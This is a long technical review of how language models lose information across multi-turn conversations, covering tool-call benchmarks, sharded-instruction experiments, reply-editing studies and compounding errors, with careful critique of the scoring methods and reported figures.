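Every model in the appendix scored higher when the earlier tool calls and results were restored, even though this put more text between an old fact and the request that needs it. GPT-4o, for example, went from 43.5% to 49.0%, and o1 from 48.2% to 55.2%. On long-range items alone, 15 of the 19 models improved, and the average across all 19 rose by 4.3 points. If length in tokens were the main problem, scores should have dropped. The restored record evidently helps more than the added length hurts, at least in dialogues this short.

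The average gap between long-range items and the rest grew from 9.6 points to 11.1 because the rest gained more. This change is small enough to be chance. If it isn't, the extra text may have slightly hurt recall of distant facts, or old records may be less useful for long-range items.

With the record restored, the average drop between the first and second tasks also shrinks, from 16.6 points to 11.0. So about a third of that drop came from the harness withholding the record, and an engineer could recover those points without changing the model. The gains were about the same in every round (5.7, 5.8 and 4.9 points), which again gives no sign of a problem specific to distance.

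### Strict matching and the case of GPT-5

All these estimates rely on the benchmark's definition of "wrong". The best reason to question that definition is that GPT-5 got only 49.1% of the WildToolBench tasks right but scored 96.7% on the telecom part of τ²-Bench.

In Yu and colleagues' comparison of ten models, GPT-5 came first on τ-Bench and τ²-Bench telecom, but last on the second version of the Berkeley leaderboard (58.3%) and second to last on the third (28.5%). It did well on the broader fourth version. The second version consists of single requests, so there is no earlier conversation from which to lose information. GPT-5's weakness on tests of this sort therefore can't come mainly from hidden information.

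These tests check different things. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) describes the leaderboard's multi-turn part, where a script plays the user and each of the 800 items has one reference sequence of calls. An item fails as soon as the model makes no call on a turn where the reference has one. *PROOF-Gen* points out that this applies regardless of what the model wrote in its reply, whereas τ²-Bench checks whether the system ends up in the right state. An agent that takes an unusual route to the right booking can therefore pass τ²-Bench but fail a test that matches calls.

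WildToolBench accepts any valid order of calls but rejects extra ones. If redundant calls had counted as successes, GPT-5's task accuracy would have risen from 49.1% to 65.2%, moving it ahead of GPT-4o, which would have risen from 54.9% to 61.4%. Gemini 2.0 Thinking would have stayed ahead of both, rising from 61.0% to 70.0%.

That is an upper limit on the rule's effect, since some redundant calls are harmful. Even at that limit, GPT-5 fails more than a third of the tasks. So strict matching probably explains why GPT-5 ranks below an older model, but not why all the models do badly.

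An agent that has lost a detail can often ask τ²-Bench's simulated user for it again and still succeed, so GPT-5's 96.7% on telecom doesn't show that it recovers omitted details well either. WildToolBench counts such a needless question as a failure.

Call matching can also be too lenient. Some Berkeley items withhold a required value for one turn, and under the instructions, the model should ask for it. According to *Asking Earns Nothing*, the model's response on that turn does not affect its score, so a model that guesses scores no lower than one that asks. The benchmark's developers added a check but removed it eight days later.

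Strict matching could create some of the long-range gap. A careful agent might look up a forecast or price again before acting on it, and has more reason to as time passes, particularly when the harness has hidden the first result. WildToolBench would count the repeated lookup as redundant. The papers don't break down errors by type of hidden information, so it is unclear how often this happens.

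### Tests from 2025 and 2026 that vary distance

Several recent tests look at distance more directly. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *BioMem*, come closest to changing only distance. They used long conversations on medical topics, with questions that require evidence from earlier sessions. They varied the distance by moving irrelevant sessions from one side of the evidence to the other, which kept the content and total length the same.

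A-MEM's answer score stayed above 81% until the evidence was about 26,000 tokens back, then fell to 76.7% at the greatest distances, up to 42,000 tokens. A-MEM is a system that stores linked notes about a conversation. LightMem, another memory system, showed no consistent trend. Distance may therefore have lowered A-MEM's score by about five points, but over much more text than a typical C³-Bench dialogue contains.

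Both systems search stored notes and give the model the results instead of the conversation itself, so the experiment tests retrieval as much as the model. Retrieval mattered far more than distance. A-MEM scored 89.7% when it found all the required evidence and 43.2% when it didn't, though some questions may be harder both to find evidence for and to answer.

Li and colleagues also show that an uncontrolled comparison can mislead. Across different questions, the share that A-MEM answered perfectly fell from about 95% for the shortest histories to 74% for the longest. But when they varied the amount of irrelevant earlier conversation for the same 100 questions, the score rose slightly with length, from 78.3% to 83.0%. The controlled test covered a narrower range of lengths, which may explain some of the difference. The rest is probably because questions with long histories are harder. The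 long-range gap in C³-Bench also comes from an uncontrolled comparison. Models that read the whole conversation, without a memory system, showed no significant decline as histories grew.

*ProactBench* (2026) tests whether newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, offer something useful after finishing a task, based on a specific detail the user mentioned earlier. It measures how each of 16 models' scores changed with the number of turns since that detail first came up. For 15 models, the change was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The other, Gemini 3.1 Pro, lost 3.3 points per turn.

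With 16 models, one such exception could easily be chance. But the other 15 results don't prove that distance is harmless. For GPT-5.5, the data are compatible with anything between a loss of 3.9 points per turn and a gain of 3.1. The average across all 16 models is a loss of about 0.9 points per turn, which would make a small but real difference over a long conversation. The test is also observational, and it relies mainly on word matching to estimate when a detail first came up. It measures failures to offer unrequested help, which are not the same as wrong values in tool calls.

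Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) built 400 tool-call tasks for *Mem2ActBench*, with parameters that appear only in earlier sessions. They sorted the tasks by where the earliest relevant detail appeared in the history. Most of the memory systems did worst when that detail was in the second quarter, and better when it was near the beginning or the end. A-MEM's score for filling in parameters fell from about 36% to 25% in the second quarter. If distance were the only cause, details from the first quarter should have been the hardest to use.

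Shen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 models, which are now old, and each quarter contains different tasks. When they gave the model exactly the right memories, its score rose to 53.8%, from a best of 30.7% with ordinary retrieval. Poor retrieval was a major obstacle, but the model still got many parameters wrong even when given the relevant facts.

Other tests that seem to be about distance vary the length of the conversation instead. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) puts the same yes-or-no question after 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 earlier turns, but the question doesn't depend on any of them. The Berkeley leaderboard has a long-context category, where length can cause failures unrelated to recall. *CAREFUL-Bench* (2026) reports that between 1 and 62 of its 200 conversations, depending on the model, ended because the prompt no longer fit in the context window, which counts as a failure. The models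 were small and open, and the researchers capped the window at about 65,000 tokens.

### An experiment that would isolate distance

None of these tests varies distance alone for an agent that reads the transcript itself and has to fill in a tool call. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to build. It could use the traveler who gives the date 14 March and later asks for a hotel room, plus three unrelated exchanges, for example about a recipe, a spreadsheet and a poem. The "near" version would put these exchanges before the date, and the "far" version would put them between the date and the hotel request. Both versions would have the same words, number of turns and correct tool call.

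The text between the date and the request must not repeat the date, because that would shorten the distance, and it must not mention a competing date. Both versions should open with the same neutral exchange so that the date is never the first thing in the conversation. The scoring should record whether the agent used the right date, used a wrong one or asked, and ignore harmless extra calls.

Further versions could change one other thing at a time. Adding a second missing fact would test the $p^k$ explanation, and adding a cancelled date would test interference. Making the three exchanges much longer without adding more would separate the effect of token count from that of turn count.

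Using each dialogue as its own control reduces the number of dialogues the experiment needs. If 15% of dialogues have different outcomes in the two versions, about 270 dialogues would give an 80% chance of detecting a 6.6-point effect, the size of GPT-4o's corrected gap. The same chance of detecting a 3-point effect would require about 1,300.

Reanalyzing existing data would take less work and could be done first. Yu and colleagues have released the tasks and the responses of all 57 models they tested. Someone could label each late task with the distance to its oldest needed fact, the number of facts, the number of competing values and the kind of response required, then estimate the effect of distance with the other three held constant. With only 179 long-range items, the estimate would be rough, but it would show whether much of the gap remains after accounting for the other three factors.

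## Experiments that reveal one instruction over several turns

The long-range gap in C³-Bench is hard to interpret because the long-range items are different tasks from the other items. Another kind of experiment keeps the task and its facts the same and changes only whether the user states the facts all at once or over several turns. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) splits complete instructions into pieces, called shards, and has a simulated user reveal one per turn. Most later experiments of this kind reuse its tasks.

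The method doesn't isolate the effect of distance either. Spreading an instruction over several turns moves some facts further back, but it also puts the model's own replies, including its mistakes, between them, so the experiments measure the combined effect.

### A snowball problem in five pieces

One of the instructions is a school word problem. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60 for a fight with his sister. Eight melt each hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours.

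The sharded version reveals this in five messages:

1. How long until Jay is ready for his snowball fight?
2. His opponent is his sister.
3. He makes 20 snowballs an hour.
4. He wants 60 altogether.
5. Two of them melt every 15 minutes.

The first shard always states the goal, and the others can come in any order. After four shards, a model can work out an answer of three hours, but the fifth makes that answer wrong. The fifth message doesn't contain a question, so the model has to infer that the question from the first turn still needs an answer.

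Laban and Hayashi compare three ways of giving the model the same problem:

- In the full condition, it gets the original wording in one message.
- In the concatenated condition, it gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- In the sharded condition, it gets one shard per turn.

Splitting an instruction changes its wording, which could make it harder to understand. The concatenated condition tests for this by presenting the new wording in a single turn.

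GPT-4o drafted the shards. Laban and Hayashi then kept an instruction only if the score with concatenated shards was at least 80% of the score with the original text, and they reviewed the remaining instructions by hand. This selection helps explain why scores with concatenated shards were later close to those with the original text.

### The simulated user and the tasks

A small model, GPT-4o-mini, plays the user. It has all the shards, picks the one that best fits the conversation so far and rephrases it. If the model being tested asks how many snowballs Jay wants, the simulated user can answer with the fourth shard. The tested model isn't told that the first message is incomplete or that more will follow.

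GPT-4o-mini also classifies each reply, for example as a clarifying question, a refusal or an attempt at an answer. A program then scores the attempts. The conversation ends when an attempt is correct or the shards run out. A model can therefore make several attempts in the sharded condition but only one in the others, which should favor the sharded condition. Laban and Hayashi inspected about 200 conversations and found that errors in the simulation had hurt the model in fewer than 2% of them.

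There are six kinds of task:

- Code: write a Python function.
- Database: write a query in the database language SQL.
- Actions: write the tool calls that a request needs.
- Math: solve a school word problem.
- Data-to-text: write a caption for a table.
- Summary: summarize about 20 documents, with citations.

The first four are scored pass or fail, and the other two from 0 to 100. Laban and Hayashi ran each of 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations at a cost of about $5,000. The models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

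### Average score, aptitude and unreliability

Ten runs of the same instruction show how much a model's results vary as well as how good they are. If $S_i$ is the score in run $i$ and $N$ is the number of runs, the three measures for an instruction are:

$$\bar P=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_i \qquad A=\text{percentile}_{90}(S) \qquad U=\text{percentile}_{90}(S)-\text{percentile}_{10}(S)$$

$\bar P$ is the average score. The aptitude $A$ is roughly the model's score on a good run, and the unreliability $U$ is the gap between its scores on a good run and a bad one. Laban and Hayashi average each measure over all instructions.

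They give an example with ten pass-or-fail instructions and ten runs of each. With the full text, the model always solves nine and never solves the tenth. With shards, its average falls to 60, which can happen in quite different ways:

| What happens to the ten instructions | Average | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text: nine always solved, one never | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| Shards: six always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
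| Shards: three solved in 6 of 10 runs, six in 7 of 10, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Shards: three always solved, five in 6 of 10 runs, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

The paper prints an unreliability of 60 for the last row, but five unreliable instructions out of ten give 50.

Across the 15 models, aptitude was 16% lower and unreliability 112% higher with shards than with the full text. The gap between a good and a bad run of the same instruction averaged about 50 points. Laban and Hayashi conclude that models lose reliability much more than ability.

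The measures exaggerate that contrast. On a pass-or-fail task, any instruction that a model solves in two to eight of its ten runs scores 100 for both aptitude and unreliability. A model could drop from eight successes to two on every instruction, losing three quarters of its average score, and neither measure would change. The modest fall in aptitude shows that models can still solve most of the instructions at least occasionally, but not that their chances are nearly as good as before.

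Even so, the result rules out the explanation that certain shards are impossible to understand in conversation. If they were, the same instructions would fail every time, as in the second row of the table, but a model often uses all the facts in one run and misses something in the next.

Lowering the temperature, a parameter that controls how random the model's word choice is, helped little. With the temperature at zero, GPT-4o's unreliability was 2.8 on full instructions but about 30 on sharded ones, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. Outputs still vary slightly at this setting, and a small difference early in a conversation can change the rest of it.

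### How far the scores fell

Laban and Hayashi describe the overall result as a fall from 90% to 65%. These figures don't match a plain average of their published scores, which falls from 84% to 49% on the four pass-or-fail tasks. Their other main figure, a loss of 39%, does match. It is a relative loss, meaning that a model kept on average 61% of its full score on a task, compared with 95.1% when the shards were concatenated.

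The averages below come from the published scores of the individual models. Two models have no Summary score.

| Task | Full | Concatenated | Sharded | Relative loss, full to sharded (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 72.1 | 65.6 | 50.6 | 30 |
| Math | 87.1 | 86.2 | 60.4 | 31 |
| Data-to-text | 35.5 | 35.9 | 24.2 | 32 |
| Summary | 21.9 | 21.0 | 14.0 | 36 |
| Actions | 90.0 | 89.5 | 50.8 | 44 |
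| Database | 87.6 | 80.9 | 35.6 | 59 |

Every model lost points on every task, except that Cohere's Command A held steady in Data-to-text. Strong models lost about as large a share of their points as weak ones, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest. The new wording accounts for about a third of the average drop in Code, but almost none of it in Actions and Math.

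The Actions task matters most for agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 97.8% to 36.3% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 95.4% to 33.3%, but the older Llama 3.3 70B fell only from 95.0% to 71.0%. The scoring may partly explain this odd result, because these instructions require several tool calls and the evaluator requires all of them in one answer. If a user asks about the weather in Boston and adds Denver a turn later, a model that looks up Boston and then Denver has done what the user wanted, but neither of its answers contains both calls.

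Other results fit this explanation. In five of the six tasks, conversations with the shortest replies scored higher than those with the longest. Actions was the exception, with 41.5% for the shortest replies and 50.8% for the longest, as expected if the short replies contained only the latest call. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation directly, though the published logs would make that fairly easy. Until someone does, the 44% loss in Actions is not a good estimate of how often an agent forgets what a user said.

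### Two turns are enough

Laban and Hayashi also varied the number of pieces, or shards, in each instruction. They made versions of 31 instructions with one to eight shards each and tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on them. Both models became much less reliable with just two shards, and adding more made little further difference.

This counts against the idea that models drop each earlier fact with some fixed probability. If a model recovered each fact 90% of the time, it would recover all seven earlier facts in only 48% of cases, so it should do far worse with eight turns than with two. As in C³-Bench, most of the harm comes from needing information from earlier turns at all.

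Having several turns isn't harmful in itself. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4o-mini did noticeably worse at translating a German document into English when the simulated user gave it two sentences at a time instead of the whole document. New sentences only add to a translation, whereas the fifth snowball shard changes an answer that the model may already have given.

### Four proposed causes

Laban and Hayashi searched their conversations for habits that go with failure, and they propose four causes.

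**Answering too early.** In Code and Math, models scored 30.9% when their first attempt came in the first fifth of the conversation and 64.4% when it came in the last fifth. Instructions that lead a model to answer early may also be harder, which could explain part of the gap. Even with late first attempts, models scored well below the average of about 80% for full instructions on these two tasks, so early answers are probably not the whole explanation.

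**Building on old answers.** Models tend to patch an earlier attempt instead of starting again, and their answers get longer. By the end of a sharded conversation, attempts were 20% to 300% longer than answers to the full instruction. Even the correct programs were 27% longer. If a model has written "three hours" and a page of working, it may add a correction for melting when it should redo the calculation.

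**Neglecting the middle turns.** This is the only one of the four that concerns where a fact was stated. In the Summary task, the user adds two documents per turn, and the citations show which ones the model used. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of citations went to documents from that turn, compared with 8% each for the second and third turns. Documents from the first turn were also cited more than those from the middle turns. Mem2ActBench similarly found the worst results for details in the second quarter of the history.

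The Summary instructions run to tens of thousands of tokens, so models may not overlook a date given in the middle of a short chat in the same way. Neglect of middle turns also can't explain the failures in two-turn conversations, which have no middle turn. At the second turn of the Summary task, models cited the documents from both turns about equally.

**Writing too much.** For each model and instruction, Laban and Hayashi sorted the ten runs by reply length. In Code, the shortest fifth scored 55.3% and the longest fifth 42.5%. This comparison is better controlled than the one for early answers because it holds the model and the instruction fixed. It is still uncertain whether longer replies cause the lower scores, since models may write longer replies after a conversation has gone wrong.

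Only experiments that change the model's replies can show whether those replies cause the failures. Researchers have since done this by replacing past replies with neutral text.

### A mismatch of intent

In February 2026, Liu, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, repeated the experiment on the four pass-or-fail tasks. They put the shards in a logical order to make the conversations more coherent. They think Laban and Hayashi shuffled the shards at random, but Laban and Hayashi's simulated user chose whichever shard fitted best.

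Ordering the shards helped little. GPT-4o-mini averaged 53.6% with ordered shards, against 50.4% in the original experiment, and its scores with full instructions were nearly identical in the two papers. The much newer GPT-5.2 did worse, averaging 48.5% with ordered shards. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 averaged 92.7% with full instructions, but the four task scores they give for it average 91.1%. DeepSeek V3.2, in its reasoning mode, fell from 94.7% with full instructions to 60.8% with ordered shards.

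Liu and colleagues argue that such failures come from misunderstanding what the user wants, not from lack of ability. A model trained to be helpful gives a provisional answer when a request is vague, and it fills the gaps with what a typical user would probably mean. They express this by splitting the probability of a response $R$, given the conversation $C$, into two parts:

$$P(R\mid C)=\sum_{I} P(R\mid I)\,P(I\mid C)$$

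Here $I$ is a possible intent. $P(I\mid C)$ is how likely the model is to read the conversation that way (inference), and $P(R\mid I)$ is how well it carries out that reading (execution). In the snowball problem, one reading includes the melting and another ignores it.

If the full condition measures only execution, GPT-5.2 executes correctly 91.1% of the time. If a wrong reading of the instruction also never leads to a correct answer, it must infer the instruction correctly in $48.5/91.1 \approx 53\%$ of sharded conversations.

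That calculation can't test the theory, because it assumes from the start that the entire loss comes from inference. In the formula, once the model has settled on an intent, the rest of the conversation no longer affects its response. But a model might understand that snowballs melt and still make a mistake while correcting its earlier calculation, in which case the clutter in the conversation has harmed execution.

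The next step in Liu and colleagues' argument is weaker. They say a larger model can't recover the critical details users leave out, because those details are absent from the conversation. That is true of the snowball problem after four messages but not after five. By the last turn of a completed sharded conversation, the user has stated every shard, and models that received the same shards in one message kept 95.1% of their score on the full instruction.

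Liu and colleagues concede later in the paper that the model usually has the facts but fails to infer how the user wants them applied. Their remedy supports this. A second model rewrites the conversation as one clear request, which raises GPT-5.2's average by 24 points and could not do so if the facts were missing.

Liu and colleagues' claim about ability is better supported. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained five small open models on sharded math problems, using the models' own single-message behavior, and brought them to between 92% and 100% of their single-message scores. The models could evidently solve the problems all along. But the result also shows that training can fix the behavior, contrary to Liu and colleagues' claim that training alone can't.

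Liu and colleagues argue that larger models won't help because relative degradation stays constant at about 60% across the original 15 models. That figure appears to be the share of performance that models kept, which averaged 61%. The average loss was 39%, though their introduction puts it at about 30%. The loss also varied between models, from 34% to 50%, and between tasks for the same model. GPT-4.1 lost 25% of its score in Code and 51% in Database.

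Liu and colleagues identify a real limitation, which is that the simulated user never objects to a wrong assumption. If the model answers that Jay needs three hours, the simulated user just mentions the melting, and the model might treat the lack of objection as approval. A real user who had thought about it would probably say that three hours can't be right.

### Scores for newer models

Laban's team reran the tests on models from GPT-5 onward and found an average loss of 33%, down from 39% in the original 2025 tests, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. In Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%. The article measures the loss in sharded scores against concatenated scores, while the original 39% is measured against full scores. Against concatenated scores, the original loss was about 36%, so the improvement may be smaller than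 it looks.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested five models on all six tasks in September 2026. Averaged over the tasks, the gap between full and sharded scores was:

| Model | Gap (points) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 16.4 |
| GPT-4o | 19.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.4 |

GPT-4o was also in the original experiment, where the same average fell by 28.4 points. Li and colleagues used a temperature of zero and scored only the final reply, and the nine-point difference between the two studies' results for GPT-4o shows how much such choices can matter. Comparing models within one study is safer. In the newer study, GPT-5.6 Luna's gap is 5.6 points smaller than GPT-4o's, a modest improvement.

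Li and colleagues conclude that a model that scores better on full instructions isn't necessarily more robust in conversation. Grok 4.5 had the best score on full instructions but only the second-smallest gap. This is weak evidence because it comes from only five models, and Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna still had smaller gaps than the three older models.

Li and colleagues found relatively large losses on the Actions and Database tasks for all the models, and the smallest on Summary. On Code and Math, the loss depended much more on the model.

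In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, published the same month, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) report more detailed scores. They adapted 414 of the original pass-or-fail tasks and also scored only the final reply. For four of their eight models, each pair below gives the percentage correct with one message and then with several.

| Model | Code | Math | Database | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
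| GPT-5.6 Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99 → 99 | 97 → 73 | 99 → 42 | 98 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |

Average accuracy across all eight models and four tasks fell from 91.7% to 55.4%, a relative loss of 40%. That is about the same as in 2025, but the results for Code changed a lot. Gemini 3.7 Flash lost nothing there, and GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only three points each, so models don't inevitably lose track of a sharded instruction. The losses in Code may be smaller because companies have trained their models heavily for long coding sessions.

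The gain in Code is fragile for some models. When the simulated user asked two clarifying questions that did not change the task, Gemini 3.7 Flash dropped from 99% to 68% and Claude Sonnet 5 from 88% to 58%. GPT-5.6 Luna stayed at 92%.

### Why the Database scores barely move

In the Database column, five of the eight models solved 45 or 46 of the 107 tasks, though they range from an open model with 27 billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 5. In 2025, GPT-4o scored 42.3% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 43.8%. When models of such different ability score so similarly, the cause may lie in the tasks.

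The evaluator runs each query and requires an exact match with the expected result, so one extra column counts as a failure. A model that has already included a column the user seemed to want may keep it when the next message narrows the request. Keeping it would be a mistake in some conversations and a matter of preference in others.

Another concern is that Chen and colleagues compare several messages with the original wording in one message, and don't report a concatenated condition, in which the shards are joined in one message. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026), a November paper from the University of California, San Diego and Microsoft, includes this condition for GPT-5.4 mini on all 107 Database tasks. The model scored 56.1% over several turns and 63.6% with the shards joined, a difference of eight tasks, so the number of turns doesn't explain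 most of its failures in this test. It is unclear why the model scored so low with the shards joined, since most of the 2025 models got over 80% that way.

The same model scored 83.0% on the complete set of Code tasks over several turns. Other results in the paper come from tasks chosen because models often failed them, so they aren't estimates of the typical loss.

The measured effect of sharding can depend on the baseline. In *SCB* (2026), a test of models that listen and talk, GPT-4o Realtime scored 70.0% with the full question, 81.6% with concatenated shards and 76.6% with one shard per turn. Its score with one shard per turn was therefore 6.6 points higher than with the full question, but 5.0 points lower than with concatenated shards. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which applies the method to answering questions from retrieved documents, includes concatenated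 shards to separate the effect of rewording from that of extra turns.

### Plans that the user drops

In a normal sharded conversation, the user adds facts but never takes one back. Chen and colleagues added conversations in which the user proposes a change and then rejects it. In their math example, a customer buying four bags considers buying two instead but decides against it, so the correct answer stays the same.

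Adding a rejected proposal to the conversation lowered accuracy from 55.4% to 47.4%. Part of the drop came from the extra messages, because two neutral clarifications in the same place lowered accuracy to 51.0%. The other 3.6 points came from mentioning an alternative that no longer applied, and the new mistakes often contained the rejected value. The effect doesn't require several turns, since adding a rejected proposal also lowered accuracy from 91.7% to 84.2% when everything was in one message.

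This is close to the cancelled travel date in the experiment proposed above, and the models handle it fairly well in tool calls. In Actions, a rejected change to a tool's parameters lowered the eight models' scores by less than a point more than the neutral clarifications did. With everything in one message, Gemini 3.7 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash scored the same with or without the rejected change, and GPT-5.6 Luna scored slightly higher with it.

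## Experiments that edit the conversation or look inside the model

Researchers test whether a model's own replies cause its failures in sharded conversations by taking a finished conversation, changing one feature of it and having the model answer again.

### "Acknowledged" in place of every earlier reply

Li and colleagues then edited the conversations from their sharding tests of five models. They left the user's messages unchanged and replaced every model reply except the last with "Acknowledged". The model wrote a new final reply, which they scored as usual. In the snowball problem, the conversation would still contain the five messages about Jay, but not the model's premature answer of three hours.

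Over 2,973 conversations, this edit raised the average score from 55.0 to 57.7 out of 100, a gain of 2.7 points (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.1). The gap between full and sharded scores averaged 18.6 points for the same five models, so the edit recovered about a seventh of it.

Replacing a long reply with one word also shortens the conversation, which might itself raise scores. To check, Li and colleagues repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. They selected 300 conversations in advance, ten for each combination of model and task, and 264 gave usable results. The short replacement raised scores by 6.9 points and the length-matched one by 6.8. The content of the old replies therefore seems to matter much more than their length, although the results can't rule out a length effect of up to about four points. Li and colleagues also matched length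 by word count, and for Qwen3-14B the number of tokens still differed substantially.

### Why the average gain is small

The average combines large changes in both directions. On the four pass-or-fail tasks, the edit turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures, for a net gain of 108 conversations out of 1,924, or 5.6 percentage points.

Some of these conversations would have changed anyway, because a model doesn't always give the same answer to the same text. Li and colleagues measured this with an unedited-replay control. They took 40 conversations in which Qwen3-14B had lost points and had it write the final reply again with nothing changed. Replacing the old replies scored 35.8 points higher than this control, so the edit does more than give the model another try. The figure is far above 2.7 because these conversations had all gone wrong, so their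 scores had much more room to rise than to fall. Most sharded conversations on the pass-or-fail tasks had gone right, and in those the old replies were often harmless or useful.

The effect also depends on the task. Scores rose by 22.3 points in Actions, where all five models improved, and fell by 13.3 points in Code, where four of the five did worse. In Code, an earlier reply often contains a program that the model can build on.

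The gain in Actions may come largely from the scoring, which requires all the tool calls in one answer. If an earlier call has disappeared from the transcript, the model will probably repeat it in its last reply. This fits the suspicion that the Actions task overstates how often models forget. Scores on the other five tasks fall by an average of 1.2 points.

DeepSeek V3.2 also pulls the average down. It lost 14.9 points, while the other four models gained 7.1 on average. The reason is unclear. A model whose context shows it answering "Acknowledged" four times in a row may do so a fifth time. Li and colleagues mention that their filler creates a regular pattern of its own, but they don't report how often models continued that pattern.

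### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues replaced a single model reply and let the model rewrite all its later replies, keeping the user's messages unchanged. They call this Turn Surgery.

The experiment used only conversations in which the model had done worse with the sharded instruction than with the full one. On the pass-or-fail tasks, the model had to have solved the full instruction and failed the sharded one. On Data-to-text and Summary, it had to have scored at least 10 points lower on the sharded one. Before seeing any results, the researchers selected 237 of the 977 qualifying conversations, taking up to eight for each combination of model and task. Editing each reply except the last, one at a time, gave 1,440 usable reruns, about six per conversation.

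In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one edit raised the score. With every conversation weighted equally, 57.6% of single edits made no difference, 31.5% helped and 10.8% hurt. In 76 of the 157 conversations on pass-or-fail tasks (48.4%), at least one edit turned failure into success.

These "at least one" figures are a lenient measure of the edits' effect. If a rerun had a 10% chance of succeeding by luck, six reruns would produce at least one success in 47% of conversations. A failed pass-or-fail conversation also can't score any lower. The unedited-replay control, in which Li and colleagues reran the later turns without the edit, is more informative. Of 219 edits to the 40 Qwen3-14B conversations, 57 did better than the unedited rerun, 127 did the same and 35 did worse, for an average gain of 8.5 points. The average gain over the original scores in all 237 conversations was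 14.8 points. The two averages cover different conversations, but part of the larger gain probably comes from trying again.

Li and colleagues also repeated the edit with the largest effect in each of 60 selected conversations. Only 43 gave the same kind of result (better, same or worse) in all three runs, so the 63.7% doesn't estimate how many failures a single bad reply causes. The edits do show that harmful replies are scattered, since two thirds of the conversations with any helpful edit had more than one.

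The position of the edited reply mattered little. Edits near the start of a conversation helped slightly more (a correlation of −0.139 between relative position and effect), perhaps because the model then has more later replies to redo. The number of turns between the edited reply and the final request was unrelated to the effect (a correlation of −0.005), so an old reply apparently does as much damage as a recent one. These correlations concern only the position of the model's own replies and don't measure how well a model recalls a date that the user gave long ago.

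### Real conversations with the replies left out

Sharded conversations are artificial because every message adds to one problem. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) used 350 logged conversations between people and chatbots, each five to ten rounds long. GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models answered the user's later messages with either all or part of the history, and GPT-5 judged which answer was better.

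Every model did clearly worse with no history. By a fairly lenient standard, three of the four models answered about as well with a one-sentence summary of each earlier reply, or with only the latest exchange, as they did with the full history. Keeping only the user's messages was enough for one model. Models evidently need something from the earlier replies, but seldom the full text, partly because many of the later messages make sense on their own (36.4%, by GPT-5's classification).

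In this test, the earlier replies came from the chatbots in the logs, not from the model being tested. When Huang and colleagues used each model's own replies instead, the model often did about as well without them as with them.

They also looked for cases where an old reply makes a new one worse, which they call context pollution. In one example, a user gets code for a data-analysis method called UMAP and later asks for a different method, t-SNE. The model keeps a setting from the UMAP code, which causes a bug. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, flagged such problems in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2 (14.3%).

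For the three most common kinds of pollution, 96 cases in total, Huang and colleagues replaced the old replies with equally long passages from Wikipedia or unrelated code and ran GPT-5.2 again. None of the new replies was flagged. They conclude that the content of old replies causes the pollution, not the amount of text, which agrees with the length-matched test by Li and colleagues. But a result close to zero was almost guaranteed, because a model can't carry over something it has never seen, such as a UMAP setting. They also didn't rerun the unedited conversations, so some cases might have disappeared by chance. Checking whether the new replies were correct would have been more informative.

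Huang and colleagues did check correctness on 103 sharded math problems. Leaving out the model's earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy. In some of the problems this fixed, the model had invented a detail in an early turn and relied on it until the end.

### Errors that make further errors likelier

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, has about a 50% chance of completing $\ln 0.5/\ln 0.99 \approx 69$ steps without a mistake. Errors add up over a long task even if the error rate stays constant. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) found that the error rate also rises as the task goes on.

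Their task needs no planning or outside knowledge. The first message pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model is given a word and adds that word's number to a running total. Most of the models did the first step almost perfectly, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. An update counted as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an early mistake didn't automatically make later updates count as wrong.

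Sinha and colleagues separated the effect of earlier mistakes from that of a longer conversation by writing artificial histories in which a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measuring accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, smaller models did worse than at the start, while the largest, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were nearly perfect. As the share of wrong totals rose, accuracy fell, even for the largest models. All the histories had the same number of turns in the same format, so length can't explain the difference. They call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from training models to predict likely text, since a transcript full of wrong sums is likely to continue with another one.

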